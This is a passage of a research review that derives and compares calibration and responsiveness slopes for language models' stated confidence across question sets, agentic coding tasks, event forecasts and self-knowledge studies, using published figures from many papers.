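LifeEval can't separate the effect of reasoning on slope from that of release date. All five models from 2024 have slopes of 0.40 or less, and all six from 2025 have slopes of 0.67 or more. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only chat model from 2025, has a slope of 0.81.

The labels also poorly predict how the models performed elsewhere in the study. On logic problems from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 97% right, about the same as DeepSeek-R1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, both marketed as reasoning models, got 42% and 45%, not far above the other chat models. Yet the two Sonnets had LifeEval slopes of 0.82 and 0.67, so a model evidently doesn't have to be good at hard logic problems to adjust its confidence on LifeEval.

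The correlation between stated confidence and the true probability averaged 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models. With a correlation of 0.94, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have a responsiveness slope of 0.94², or 0.88. The reasoning models' average slope of 0.83 is close to that and implies a recalibration slope of roughly 0.88/0.83, or 1.06. So a calibrated forecaster with slightly imperfect information would show most of the small hard-easy effect that remains in these models. The same calculation would mean little for the chat models, because their average combines slopes as different as 0.00 and 0.81.

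Some of the models may have known the life tables by heart. Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 read the reasoning in all 8,261 answers to the 751 questions that every model completed, and judge whether it drew on specific values from the tables. The judge found strong evidence of this in 71.5% of DeepSeek-R1's answers, 71.0% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 50.1% of o3's, but in less than 1% of the answers from either Sonnet. The study then recalculated h from answers with no such evidence:

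- For Claude Sonnet 3.7, the slope stayed at 0.82, based on 692 answers.
- Claude Sonnet 4's slope rose from 0.67 to 0.74, based on 483 answers.
- DeepSeek-R1's slope stayed at 0.95, but on only 45 answers.
- For o3, the slope fell from 0.81 to 0.59, on only 36 answers.

The averages barely changed, to 0.80 for reasoning models and 0.27 for chat models. But the samples are very small for the models most likely to have memorised the tables, and a judge that reads written reasoning will miss anything a model recalls without mentioning it. The high slopes of the two Sonnets are better evidence, because these models rarely quoted the tables but still adjusted their confidence.

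A bigger limitation is that LifeEval's prompts indicate how hard each question is. Each prompt states the radius, so a model can raise its confidence simply because 20 years is a wide window. Michael and colleagues present this as an advantage, since a model that fails to respond has ignored a plain cue. A slope near 0 is therefore strong evidence that a model doesn't adjust its confidence to difficulty, but a slope near 1 may not carry over to questions whose difficulty the model has to judge for itself.

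### The same models on ordinary questions

The same study allows a look at such questions. It tested the eleven models on true-or-false trivia, science questions, reading questions from the SAT (an American college admission test) and the LSAT logic problems. Seven of the models did well on some of these sets and badly on the LSAT problems, so their average confidence can be compared with their average accuracy over a wide range. A straight line through each model's four published averages gives these responsiveness slopes on the probability scale:

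| Model | Slope across four question sets |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.31 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.30 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4o | 0.04 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.02 |

GPT-4o's slope is so low because it was more confident on the LSAT problems than on the SAT questions, even though it did much worse on them. It answered 36% of the LSAT problems correctly with a mean confidence of 86%, and 93% of the SAT questions correctly with a mean confidence of 79%. The other four models got at least 84% right on every set, so their accuracy varied too little to give a useful slope.

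Unlike the LifeEval slopes, these compare whole question sets, each with its own format. For example, the trivia prompt asked for one probability, while the science prompt asked for a probability on every option. The cleaned LSAT set has only 86 questions, so its accuracies have standard errors of about five percentage points, although that matters little when accuracies differ by 50 or 60. Each slope is also fitted to only four data points, so it is sensitive to every one of them. Still, Claude Sonnet 3.7's slope of 0.15 shows that a model can follow a stated radius closely yet lower its confidence only a little on logic problems it usually gets wrong.

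### Asking for confidence without an answer

The wording of the request can greatly change the slope. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested three models from 2024: Claude 3 Sonnet (February), Llama 3 70B (April) and GPT-4o (May). The questions covered physics, chemistry and biology at high-school, college and expert level, giving nine combinations of subject and level. The high-school and college questions came from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. The expert ones came from GPQA, a set of questions written by people who had a doctorate or were working towards one.

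The researchers compared several ways of asking a model for its confidence, and three matter most here. The ordinary prompt asks for an answer and the confidence in it. A "quiz-like" prompt asks the model to answer ten questions and estimate how many it got right. The researchers' own method, answer-free confidence estimation, also presents ten questions but asks only how many the model could answer correctly, from 0 to 10. A separate prompt then collects the answers.

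Xu and colleagues plot confidence against accuracy with a fitted line for each method, but they don't give the slopes as numbers. Their results table lists accuracy and ECE, which limit what the slopes could be. Mean confidence differs from accuracy by at most the ECE. On the expert physics and chemistry questions, where the models did worst, it is reasonable to assume that they were overconfident in every bin. If so, mean confidence equals accuracy plus ECE.

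With the ordinary prompt, for example, GPT-4o averaged 39% accuracy on expert physics and chemistry with an ECE of 46 points, so its mean confidence was about 85%. On high-school and college biology it averaged 95% with an ECE of 3.45 points, so its confidence was between 92% and 99%. Confidence therefore rose by 7 to 14 points while accuracy rose by 56, a responsiveness slope of 0.12 to 0.24. The same calculation for each model and method gives:

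| Model | Confidence with each answer | Estimated score, with answers | Estimated score, without answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.12 to 0.18 | 0.00 to 0.26 | 0.40 to 0.84 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.02 to 0.13 | −0.13 to 0.18 | 0.44 to 0.87 |
| GPT-4o | 0.12 to 0.24 | 0.34 to 0.52 | 0.58 to 0.75 |

The lower end of each range holds even if the assumption about overconfidence is wrong. For Llama and Claude without answers, the true value is probably near the lower end, because Xu and colleagues report that their method can leave models underconfident on easy tasks. No one corrected these slopes for noise, but each accuracy is an average over dozens or hundreds of questions. Noise makes up only about 4% of the variance in GPT-4o's nine accuracies, so attenuation is slight.

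Leaving out the answers raised the slope for all three models, but the paper says the method increased sensitivity to difficulty only in GPT-4o and describes the other two as relatively flat. Part of GPT-4o's gain came from asking for a score out of ten, since that raised the slope even when the model answered the questions in the same prompt. For the other two, asking for a score made no clear difference unless the answers were left out.

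Calibration error fell as well. Averaged over the nine combinations, GPT-4o's ECE dropped from 23.2 to 13.2 points and Claude's from 33.2 to 13.8. (The paper's column of averages has these two models swapped, so the 58.4% reduction that it reports for GPT-4o is really Claude's. GPT-4o's reduction was 43%.)

It isn't clear why leaving out the answers helps. Xu and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that a model asked to answer reasons mostly about the answer and defaults to a typical confidence level, while a model asked only for its confidence can consider how hard the questions are. Like any confidence stated before answering, the estimate is also about the questions rather than particular answers.

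Not every model shows this gain. In an appendix, the paper gives mean confidence for four more models, including Meta's Llama 3.2 90B. Between high-school and expert physics, the Llama model's slope was 0.36 with the ordinary prompt, 0.30 without answers, and 0.69 when the prompt asked for several guesses with a probability for each.

A further test with GPT-4o used 100 questions from each of two sets of open-ended factual questions, NQ-open and the harder SimpleQA. With the ordinary prompt, the slope between the two sets was −0.23, because the model was more confident on the set where it was less accurate. With the quiz-like prompt, the slope was 0. Without answers, the published averages give a slope of 1.32, but they are inconsistent. On SimpleQA, the reported accuracy is 36%, mean confidence is 25% and ECE is 6 points, but ECE can't be smaller than the 11-point gap between accuracy and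 mean confidence. If the accuracy and ECE are correct, the slope is between 0.87 and 1.18.

Xu and colleagues also compared the models with people, using data that the psychologists Don Moore and Paul Healy published in 2008. Even without answers, GPT-4o's confidence rose less steeply with accuracy than people's did. The people had answered different questions, because the original ones were not available, so the comparison shows a difference in pattern but doesn't measure how far models lag behind. People's slopes also vary between tests, and Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's untrained volunteers had a slope of only 0.37.

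Confidence also changed for reasons unrelated to the chance of success. The models estimated higher scores when Xu and colleagues told them to act as an expert and lower scores when told to act as a layperson, while their accuracy stayed about the same. Personas that differed in race, gender or age also shifted Llama's and Claude's confidence without much change in accuracy. Mixing personas in one system would add this variation to its stated confidence, which lowers the recalibration slope.

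Asking a model separately how hard a task is doesn't guarantee a good estimate. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study based on a graduate economics exam, models rated the difficulty of each task without solving it. They could identify the very hardest tasks, but among the rest their ratings barely tracked their own success rates. The ratings weren't probabilities, so they don't yield a calibration slope.

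### Slopes for outcomes regressed on confidence

The slopes so far come from predicting confidence from success. Shen instead predicted success from confidence, on the log-odds scale, for eleven small models on ARC-Challenge and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose wrong options reflect common misconceptions. The slope was positive in all 22 pairings of model and task, each fitted to 200 questions. Shen reports only the sign because the argument required only a positive slope, which guarantees that the correction keeps a model's answers in the same order of confidence.

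One of the 22 values can be partly recovered from an example in the paper. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on TruthfulQA, the fitted correction changed a confidence of 1.00 to 0.94 and a confidence of 0.90 to 0.696. The corrected values differ by 1.92 in log odds, and the slope is 1.92 divided by the difference in log odds between the original values. That difference depends on what number replaced 1.00, which has infinite log odds. The slope is 0.80 if the replacement was 0.99, 0.41 if it was 0.999, and 0.17 if it was 0.999999.

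On the ordinary probability scale, the same two values give a slope of 0.244/0.10, or 2.4. Answers at full confidence were much more likely to be right than answers at 90%, so differences in confidence near the top of the scale understated differences in accuracy. The log-odds slope suggests the opposite with any of the three replacements. Both slopes are correct, but a reader who saw only "calibration slope: 0.41" would be misled about how much this model's accuracy rose with ten points of confidence.

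All 22 fitted slopes were positive. If every true slope were zero and the fits were independent, this would happen about once in four million tries. The fits aren't independent, because the models answered the same questions, but the pattern is still unlikely to be due to chance. The relationship is weak, however. On the separate test questions, AUROC ranged from 0.468 to 0.655 and was below chance in five of the 22 pairings, where higher confidence went with slightly fewer right answers despite the positive slope in the fitting data. Median confidence was at least 0.80 in every pairing, so the slopes must have depended heavily on a minority of less confident answers.

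Shen did not correct for noise in the stated confidence, and that noise could have lowered these slopes. Shen also reran three models on TruthfulQA with a reworded prompt. Accuracy changed by at most four points and AUROC stayed between 0.54 and 0.58, so the weak relationship wasn't due to one particular wording.

A slope can also differ between types of item within a task. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues, who had models grade student answers, let the slope between confidence and accuracy vary with features of the item. The slope varied more for stated confidence than for the other confidence measures they tried. A single slope for such a grader is therefore an average, and could mislead a teacher who uses the grader mostly on one type of answer.

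Most studies that report a calibration slope by name are in medicine, where the model's probability refers to a patient. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* asked a language model how likely patients were to develop a dangerous loss of blood supply after a brain haemorrhage. Regressing the outcome on the log odds of the stated probability gave slopes of 0.81, 0.90 and 0.97 at three successive phases of care. The 95% intervals are wide (0.44 to 1.18 for the first phase), so the data are compatible with a perfect slope of 1 in every phase, and also with one far below it.

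*SDS screen-positive prediction from structured questionnaires in university students* gives slopes for predictions of whether students would screen positive on a mental health questionnaire. In the test data, the slope was 0.89 for a GPT model and 1.04 for a Gemini model, so the Gemini model's predictions had almost the right spread. They were still far too high, with an intercept of −1.21, which implies a chance of about 23% when the stated probability is 50%. The GPT model's intercept was −0.95, which implies a chance of about 28% at the same stated probability.

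Both studies measure how well a model predicts an event in a person's life. A model could do this well and still be poor at judging its own answers, so these slopes should not be used in place of slopes for confidence in an answer.

### Models released in 2026

Published slopes for the newest models' confidence in their answers are very hard to find. Studies usually report ECE, the Brier score or average overconfidence instead. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5. On MMMU-Pro, a set of questions that combine text and images, all eight were overconfident on average, by as much as 59.6 points. Claude Sonnet 5 did best, with 10.1 points of overconfidence and an ECE of 0.108. Because these two figures are nearly equal, the model must have been overconfident at almost every level of confidence, but the figures can't show whether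 it was equally overconfident at each level.

Some of the 2026 results give a rough idea of the slope. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) sorts answers by stated confidence. In the condition with buried evidence, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave 118 of 123 answers a confidence of 90% or more. Those answers had a mean confidence of 98.4%, and 81.4% were right. One of the three answers with confidence in the 80s was right, and neither of the two in the 60s or 70s was.

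Regressing outcomes on confidence, with each answer placed at its group's mean confidence, gives a recalibration slope of about 3.6 on the probability scale, with a standard error of about 1. Nearly all of this slope comes from five answers. If one of the two least confident answers had been right, the slope would have been 2.1.

Regressing confidence on outcomes in the same data gives a Yates slope of only 0.03, although noise has shrunk it by an unknown amount. The model seems to have been wrong more often when it expressed doubt, but it did so too rarely to flag more than four of its 26 errors. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 spread its answers more widely over the confidence scale in the same study.

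*ConfidenceBench* suggests that newer models can lower their confidence sharply when they plainly lack the information to answer a question. One of its four categories covers details such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. On these questions, models tended to state 25% confidence, the chance of a random guess among four options, and were right more often than that. Even Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the worst-calibrated model in the study, was slightly underconfident on them, although it was severely overconfident on questions about spatial reasoning and about specific words in well-known books. The hard-easy effect would predict the most overconfidence on the questions a model is least able to answer. But the wording of these questions reveals their difficulty, as the radius does in LifeEval.

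Medical exam questions offer no such cue, and the evidence on them is less encouraging. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (both from 2025), on 100 questions in each of 20 specialties. The models were most accurate and best calibrated on skin conditions, with a mean ECE of 0.041. They were least accurate on social and preventive medicine, where they were overconfident and had a mean ECE of 0.141. A responsiveness slope below 1 would produce this pattern, but the study did not fit a slope.

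*Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions* found correlations between confidence and accuracy of −0.09 for GPT-5, −0.08 for GPT-4o and −0.07 for Gemini 2.5, none significantly different from zero. The reported p-values imply only about 100 questions per model, which is too few to rule out a weak positive relationship. Using one attempt at each question would also have weakened any real correlation.

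## Does stated confidence track success on long tasks and forecasts?

An agent (a language model that runs commands and reads the results) can spend many minutes on a long task, such as fixing a bug in a large program. Attempts are expensive, so researchers often make only one per task, which shrinks the responsiveness slope. They also have to choose whether to ask for the agent's confidence before, during or after the work.

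Forecasts are harder to assess because a future event can't be rerun. LifeEval can take its probabilities from life tables, but no such table exists for an election or a product launch. The success rate p is therefore unknown, and researchers can directly estimate only the recalibration slope.

### Software tasks

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of hard software problems. One copy of a model tried to solve each task, and separate copies of the same model estimated the chance of success. One copy made its estimate before the attempt and could read the code but not run or change it. Others judged the unfinished attempt at three points, and another reviewed the finished changes.

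| Model | Tasks solved | Mean confidence before | A quarter through | Halfway | Three quarters through | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

(The "before" column adds the published overconfidence to the success rate.)

Gemini's confidence estimates before the work vary too little to track success much. If its entire shortfall from 100% confidence, which averages 1%, came from the 78 tasks it failed, its mean confidence would be only 1.3 percentage points higher on successes than on failures, a Yates slope of 0.013. Even if single attempts had a reliability of only 0.2, the corrected responsiveness slope would be about 0.06.

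Kaddour and colleagues don't report slopes, but their Brier scores put limits on them. If m is the share of tasks solved and b is the straight-line recalibration slope, then

Brier score = m(1 − m) + overconfidence² + (1 − 2b) · Var(C).

The first two terms are the score a model would get if it stated its average confidence on every task. If its actual score is higher (worse), b must be below 1/2, which means that success rises by less than five points on average for each ten-point increase in confidence.

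After the work, all three models had Brier scores higher than the sum of the first two terms, so their slopes were below 1/2. The Brier score was 0.40 and the sum 0.38 for GPT, 0.65 and 0.47 for Gemini, and 0.36 and 0.31 for Claude. Before the work, GPT's score was 0.33 and the sum was 0.35, so its slope was above 1/2. These limits on the slope are derived from one sample with 22 to 35 successes per model, and another sample could give different ones.

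AUROC was also higher for confidence stated before the work than after it in all three models (0.62 against 0.58 for GPT, 0.53 against 0.51 for Gemini and 0.64 against 0.55 for Claude), though none of the differences was significant on its own. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution raises the reviewing model's confidence and leads it to give less weight to the difficulty of the task.

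Telling the reviewer to search for bugs lowered average confidence by roughly 12 to 15 points. GPT's confidence fell by 11 points on solved tasks and 12 on failed ones, so its Yates slope rose by only 0.01. Subtracting a constant would have made the same correction. Gemini's confidence fell by 5 points on solved tasks and 18 on failed ones, which raised its slope by 0.13. Claude's fell by 8 and 16 points, which raised its slope by 0.08. These two increases would be useful if real, but neither was statistically significant.

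### Asking during the task

The table shows that Claude's mean confidence fell from 58% to 17% over the course of a task. When it passed 27%, Claude's success rate, a check of average overconfidence would have shown no problem. But throughout the attempts, each model's mean confidence on eventual successes stayed within five percentage points of its mean confidence on eventual failures. Claude's confidence fell slightly more on the attempts that succeeded.

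Confidence can also rise as work proceeds. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) gave ten models 499 software tasks from an easier benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, and asked them to estimate their probability of success after each tool call. All ten were overconfident, and the Claude Sonnet models became more so as they worked. Their confidence at first rose faster on tasks they would solve than on tasks they would fail, which improved AUROC. AUROC then fell as confidence on the failing tasks caught up. The model doing the work gave the estimates, unlike in the study by Kaddour and colleagues, which may partly explain the opposite trend.

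Stated confidence tracks success better on research tasks, but only at the end of a run. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five models search the web to answer difficult questions, with eight runs per question, and recorded the models' confidence at every step. Averaged over models and benchmarks, AUROC was at most 0.60 halfway through and 0.85 at the last step. The last-step confidence was 15 points above the average for the first 70% of the run when the answer was right, and 6 points below it when the answer was wrong. The Yates slope therefore rose by 0.21.

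Confidence remained far too high, averaging 77% halfway through and 65% at the end, while only 31% of runs succeeded. The final ECE of 0.342 equals the average overconfidence, so the models must have been overconfident across almost the whole scale. A user could rank the finished answers by confidence but could not treat the stated percentages as probabilities of success.

Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to agents changing direction. An agent that states 60% while following one lead may abandon that lead and find the answer elsewhere. Agents switched less often on coding tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, where earlier commands leave lasting changes, and AUROC was already 0.66 to 0.78 halfway through for three models. Kaddour and colleagues found an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.64 at the same stage of their software tasks, so early estimates are not always useful on coding tasks.

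### From an easier benchmark to a harder one

Asking models about tasks of different difficulty shows more directly how their stated confidence responds to difficulty. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) used two benchmarks of command-line tasks, OpenThoughts-TBLite (100 tasks) and the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 tasks). The models saw only the task description and stated a probability of success, which the researchers averaged over five replies. They estimated success rates from up to 32 attempts per task.

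All three models lowered their predictions on the harder benchmark, but by less than their success fell. Adding the published overconfidence to each success rate recovers the mean predictions, and a line through the two benchmarks gives these derived slopes:

| Model | Success rate, easier → harder | Mean confidence, easier → harder | Responsiveness slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 72.8% → 62.3% | 86% → 77% | 0.81 |
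| Tmax-9B | 55.1% → 31.5% | 77% → 56% | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% → 21.6% | 80% → 63% | 0.85 |

These slopes are much higher than the 0.02 to 0.31 that seven models had across four sets of ordinary questions, but each is fitted to only two points. A straight line always fits two points exactly, so the fit can't show whether the relationship is linear or how widely the tasks scatter around it. Rounding in the published overconfidence figures alone means GLM's slope could be anywhere from 0.71 to 0.90.

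Chance in which tasks were chosen adds more uncertainty to the slopes. If the gap between confidence and success rate varies across tasks with a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error of the slope is about 0.4 for GLM and 0.2 for the other two models. GLM's true slope could then be close to 0 or well above 1.

A slope computed between benchmarks also doesn't measure whether confidence tracks success within one. Model G, for example, recognised only the benchmark. Suvarna and colleagues give two examples from Terminal-Bench 2.1. Qwen predicted an 18% chance of success on a task it solved once in 32 attempts, and 88% on one it never solved. Two chosen examples can't establish a slope, but they show that confidence can differ widely between tasks with nearly the same success rate.

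The study's data would allow a much better estimate. With 32 attempts per task, the success rates in the earlier worked example would have a reliability of about 0.9, so a regression across the tasks within each benchmark would need little correction.

An agent's success also depends on the harness, the program that passes its commands to the computer. In a separate comparison on the easier benchmark, Qwen's average score was 43.1% with one harness and 25.0% with another. The confidence prompt does not describe the harness, so the same prediction of 80% could be about 37 points too high with the first harness and 55 with the second.

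### Training an agent on its own outcomes

An agent's past results could in principle teach it when to be confident. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, tested this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. The agent made six attempts at each training task and stated a confidence at every step. Training rewarded success and also paid each step

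1 − (C − Z)²,

where Z is the outcome of the whole attempt. On average, this reward is highest when C equals the chance of eventual success. Hathidara tried four variants, each with an added term to influence the spread of the confidences. A control run rewarded the agent for stating its confidence in the right format, but not for its accuracy.

Mean confidence over all steps fell from 0.475 to between 0.08 and 0.16, closer to the 5.7% of steps that belonged to successful attempts. That share was low partly because failed attempts ran longer. ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, but much of the improvement came from learning that success was rare. Task success stayed at about 20%.

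The ranking improved less. In the first three steps, AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, compared with 0.71 for the control. The Brier score for those steps fell from 0.229 to between 0.137 and 0.157, but always stating the average success rate would have scored about 0.16.

Hathidara reports no slope, but the Brier formula again puts bounds on it. Over all steps, the recalibration slope was below 1/2 before training and above 1/2 afterwards for at least three of the four variants. Attempt length may explain part of this change, because a step late in a long attempt is more likely to belong to a failure. In the first three steps, where length is almost no help in predicting failure, the slope was already above 1/2 before training, so the data don't show how much training changed it there.

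The trained agent became better at recognising hard tasks from the start, with AUROC at the first step, before any feedback from the game, rising from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. A responsiveness slope concerns differences between tasks, so this kind of gain could raise it. Training did not clearly help the agent tell a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task. In a second game, TextWorld, early confidence did become better at separating successful from failed attempts at the same task, but Hathidara could not attribute the gain to the calibration reward.

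Showing a model its results without retraining it has a similar effect on its level of confidence. Barkan and colleagues offered models nine coding contracts in a row, paying $1 for success and charging $1 for failure, and kept earlier results in view. They chose the contracts so that each model could solve about half. Every model continued to predict more than 50% success on average. Claude Sonnet 3.5 nevertheless learned to decline about half of the contracts, which raised its profits even though its AUROC did not improve.

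### Forecasts of events that happen once

In a forecast, the stated probability usually refers to the event itself, so it can range from 0 to 1 even on a yes-or-no question. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models on 300 questions from the US prediction market Kalshi, all of which resolved after the models' training data ended. Nel asked each model for a yes-or-no answer and a confidence from 0 to 100 that the answer was "yes".

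In the published calibration table for Claude Opus 4.5, events to which it gave less than 10% happened 19% of the time, and events to which it gave 90% or more happened 70% of the time. Placing each forecast at the mean of its bin gives a recalibration slope of 0.61 (standard error 0.10). On the log-odds scale, the slope is roughly 0.5. Claude's average forecast was 44%, and 40% of the events happened, so most of the error came from forecasts that were too extreme.

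The fitted line also reproduces the reported Brier score of 0.227, which helps check the derivation. The standard error probably understates the true uncertainty because the questions aren't independent. All of them resolved within 46 days, and some came from the same recurring series.

These data barely constrain the responsiveness slope, which could be anywhere between 0.18 and 1.65 even before allowing for sampling error. Claude's mean forecast was 18 percentage points higher for events that happened than for those that didn't, so the Yates slope is 0.18. Because of attenuation, this is a lower limit on the responsiveness slope. The upper limit is 1/0.61, or 1.65, because the product of the responsiveness slope and the calibration slope (0.61) can't exceed 1.

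The same calculation would be misleading for the other four models, which probably often stated their confidence in their own answer rather than in "yes". GPT-5.2, for example, gave a number below 50 only once in 300 questions. If it had meant the probability of "yes", it would have predicted "yes" almost every time and been right about 40% of the time, but its answers were 65.3% accurate. In the table, its "accuracy" above 90% confidence is 33.7%, but according to a separate calculation in the same paper, 72.3% of its answers at that level were right. The reported overconfidence of 62 points in that bin is therefore mostly an artefact of treating its confidence as the probability of "yes".

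Newer models have forecast more recent events, but the slope can't be determined from their published scores. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) asked agents built on eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, to forecast 287 questions using only information published before July 1, 2026. Access to news and web pages improved every model's Brier score. The best agent's squared error was about 31% lower than that of a constant 50% forecast, and on 54 questions the leading agents matched the prediction market Polymarket. The study measures calibration by ECE, which can be the same for overconfident and underconfident forecasts.

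### Forecasts that are too cautious

Forecasts that stay too close to 50% have a recalibration slope above 1. Fitted slopes clearly above 1 are hard to find for language models' forecasts of public events, although researchers do describe models as underconfident.

*Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* (Schwarz, 2026) describes forecasts by an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6, including one on whether more than 1.3 million people would vote in New York's 2025 mayoral election. The agent multiplied the 1.1 million votes in the primary by a historical ratio of 1.22 and got 1.34 million, but it called the ratio unstable and put the probability at only 25%. More than 2 million people voted. The agent's estimate was barely above the threshold, so a forecast near 50% would have been defensible, but 25% is hard to reconcile with the calculation.

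The agent gave an 8% chance to a United Nations ceasefire resolution and 10% to direct contact between the American and Venezuelan governments, and both happened. These examples came from an audit of 130 of the agent's worst forecasts, so they can't show how common the problem is. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will sometimes give 8% to an event that happens. The examples also don't suggest a slope above 1. With such a slope and no error in level, events given 10% would happen less than 10% of the time, so the two forecasts should have been even lower. If the agent underrates change in general, as Schwarz suggests in recalling the forecasters' adage that "things don't happen", its forecasts are too low on average, which is an error of level.

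*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) tests more directly whether forecasts are too cautious. It examines an earlier proposal to multiply the log odds of every forecast by √3, or about 1.73, because language models tend to hedge towards 50%. This changes a forecast of 70% to 81% and one of 30% to 19%. The correction would be right if the logistic recalibration slope were 1.73 and the intercept 0.

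The Brier score got slightly worse, rising from 0.1517 to 0.1542. If the score worsens at about the same rate on either side of the best multiplier, that multiplier was below about 1.37, the midpoint between 1 and 1.73, so the forecasts may still have been mildly underconfident. They were also averages of several predictions, and averaging removes noise that would otherwise lower the recalibration slope. If a multiplier of 1.73 was too large even for averages, it would probably be too large for the single forecasts behind them.

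## Does a slope show that a model knows its own limits?

A high responsiveness slope shows that a model states more confidence on questions it is more likely to get right. The model may be judging its own abilities, or it may only recognise questions that are hard for every model. A low slope is also ambiguous, because a model can have information about how likely it is to be right that its stated confidence doesn't reflect.

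### Questions that every model finds hard

A model's success rate on an item can be split into two parts:

p = d + u,

where d is the average success rate of other models and u is how far this model departs from that average. Suppose the model knows nothing about u and simply states d. If d and u are unrelated, then

responsiveness slope = Var(d) / (Var(d) + Var(u)).

If a model shares 90% of the variance in its success rates with other models, the slope is 0.9, even though its stated confidence contains no information about its particular strengths and weaknesses.

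Different models do seem to have trouble with largely the same tasks. In *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, Kim and Moon (2026) tested 33 models that read images, including GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on tasks such as counting objects and reading charts. In 94% of cases, the average accuracy of other models correctly predicted which of two kinds of task a model would do worse on. The models' own predictions, made before they saw the test questions, were correct in only 52% of cases, so most of these models didn't even use what is hard for models in general to predict their own results.

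To isolate self-knowledge, Kim and Moon removed from both the predictions and the accuracies whatever the other models' average could explain, then correlated what was left. A model that stated that average as its prediction would score 0. The 26 open models in this analysis had a mean correlation of 0.12, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.28.

A similar test for a slope is to regress confidence on p and d together. The coefficient on p is a partial slope, which is 0 if the model's stated confidence equals d and 1 if it equals p. Noise affects this partial slope far more than the ordinary one. In the earlier worked example, Var(p) was 0.05 and ten attempts per item added a noise variance of 0.019. If 90% of Var(p) is shared, only 0.005 is specific to the model, so the reliability is 0.005/0.024, and a true partial slope of 1 would appear as 0.21. Kim and Moon's accuracies are much less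 noisy because each one averages at least 418 questions.

Training models on their past results didn't teach them their own limits. Kim and Moon trained three models to predict their own accuracy, then tested them on kinds of task left out of the training. Average overestimation fell from 13–16 percentage points to about 2 or less. But when asked which of two new kinds of task they would do better on, the models chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time. Training a model on another model's accuracy worked about as well as training it on its own.

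### What happens without the items on which models agree

Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested models for self-knowledge on individual questions. They asked 20 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could answer each question correctly without extra help, and recorded each reply as yes or no. The six benchmarks covered factual recall, general knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific programming. To test factual recall, they used questions from SQuAD, a reading test, without the passages that contain the answers.

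The analysis treats each yes or no as the result of comparing a continuous judgment with a threshold that varies from model to model. On SQuAD, a single shared factor accounted for 55% of the variation in these judgments, and another accounted for about 68% of the variation in performance. Across questions, scores on the two factors had a correlation of 0.59.

Moran and Whiting then kept only the contested questions, meaning those that between 10% and 90% of the models answered correctly and that between 10% and 90% said they could answer. The correlation on SQuAD fell to 0.23, and it also shrank on the other benchmarks:

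| Benchmark | All questions | Contested questions |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (factual recall) | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics) | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| LegalBench (contracts) | 0.04 | −0.03 |

Most of the agreement between confidence and performance therefore came from questions that nearly all models could answer or nearly none could. One exception was a test in which Moran and Whiting asked models that had solved a MATH problem with a worked solution in view whether they could have solved it without one. In that test, the correlation barely changed, from 0.36 to 0.34.

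Some of the drop in correlation is a side effect of the filter, because narrowing the range of two variables lowers their correlation even if the relationship between them stays the same. If the filter had narrowed only one of the two scores, it would have needed to cut that score's standard deviation by about two-thirds to explain the whole drop on SQuAD. It narrowed both, so a smaller cut in each could have been enough. The paper reports 1,015 contested SQuAD questions in a sample of 1,000, so it is unclear how many questions the filter removed.

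Two other tests don't depend on this filter in the same way. Moran and Whiting compared a model's own confidence, averaged over 20 replies, with the share of all models that said yes, as predictors of the model's success. The share was the better predictor in six of seven comparisons. For Claude 3 Haiku on SQuAD, the AUROC was 0.75 with the share and 0.62 with the model's own confidence.

They also compared pairs of models to check whether the more confident one on a question was more likely to be right. The rank correlation (0 means no relationship) was only 0.037 on SQuAD and 0.025 on Omni-MATH. Among models of similar accuracy, the correlation disappeared on every benchmark except MATH.

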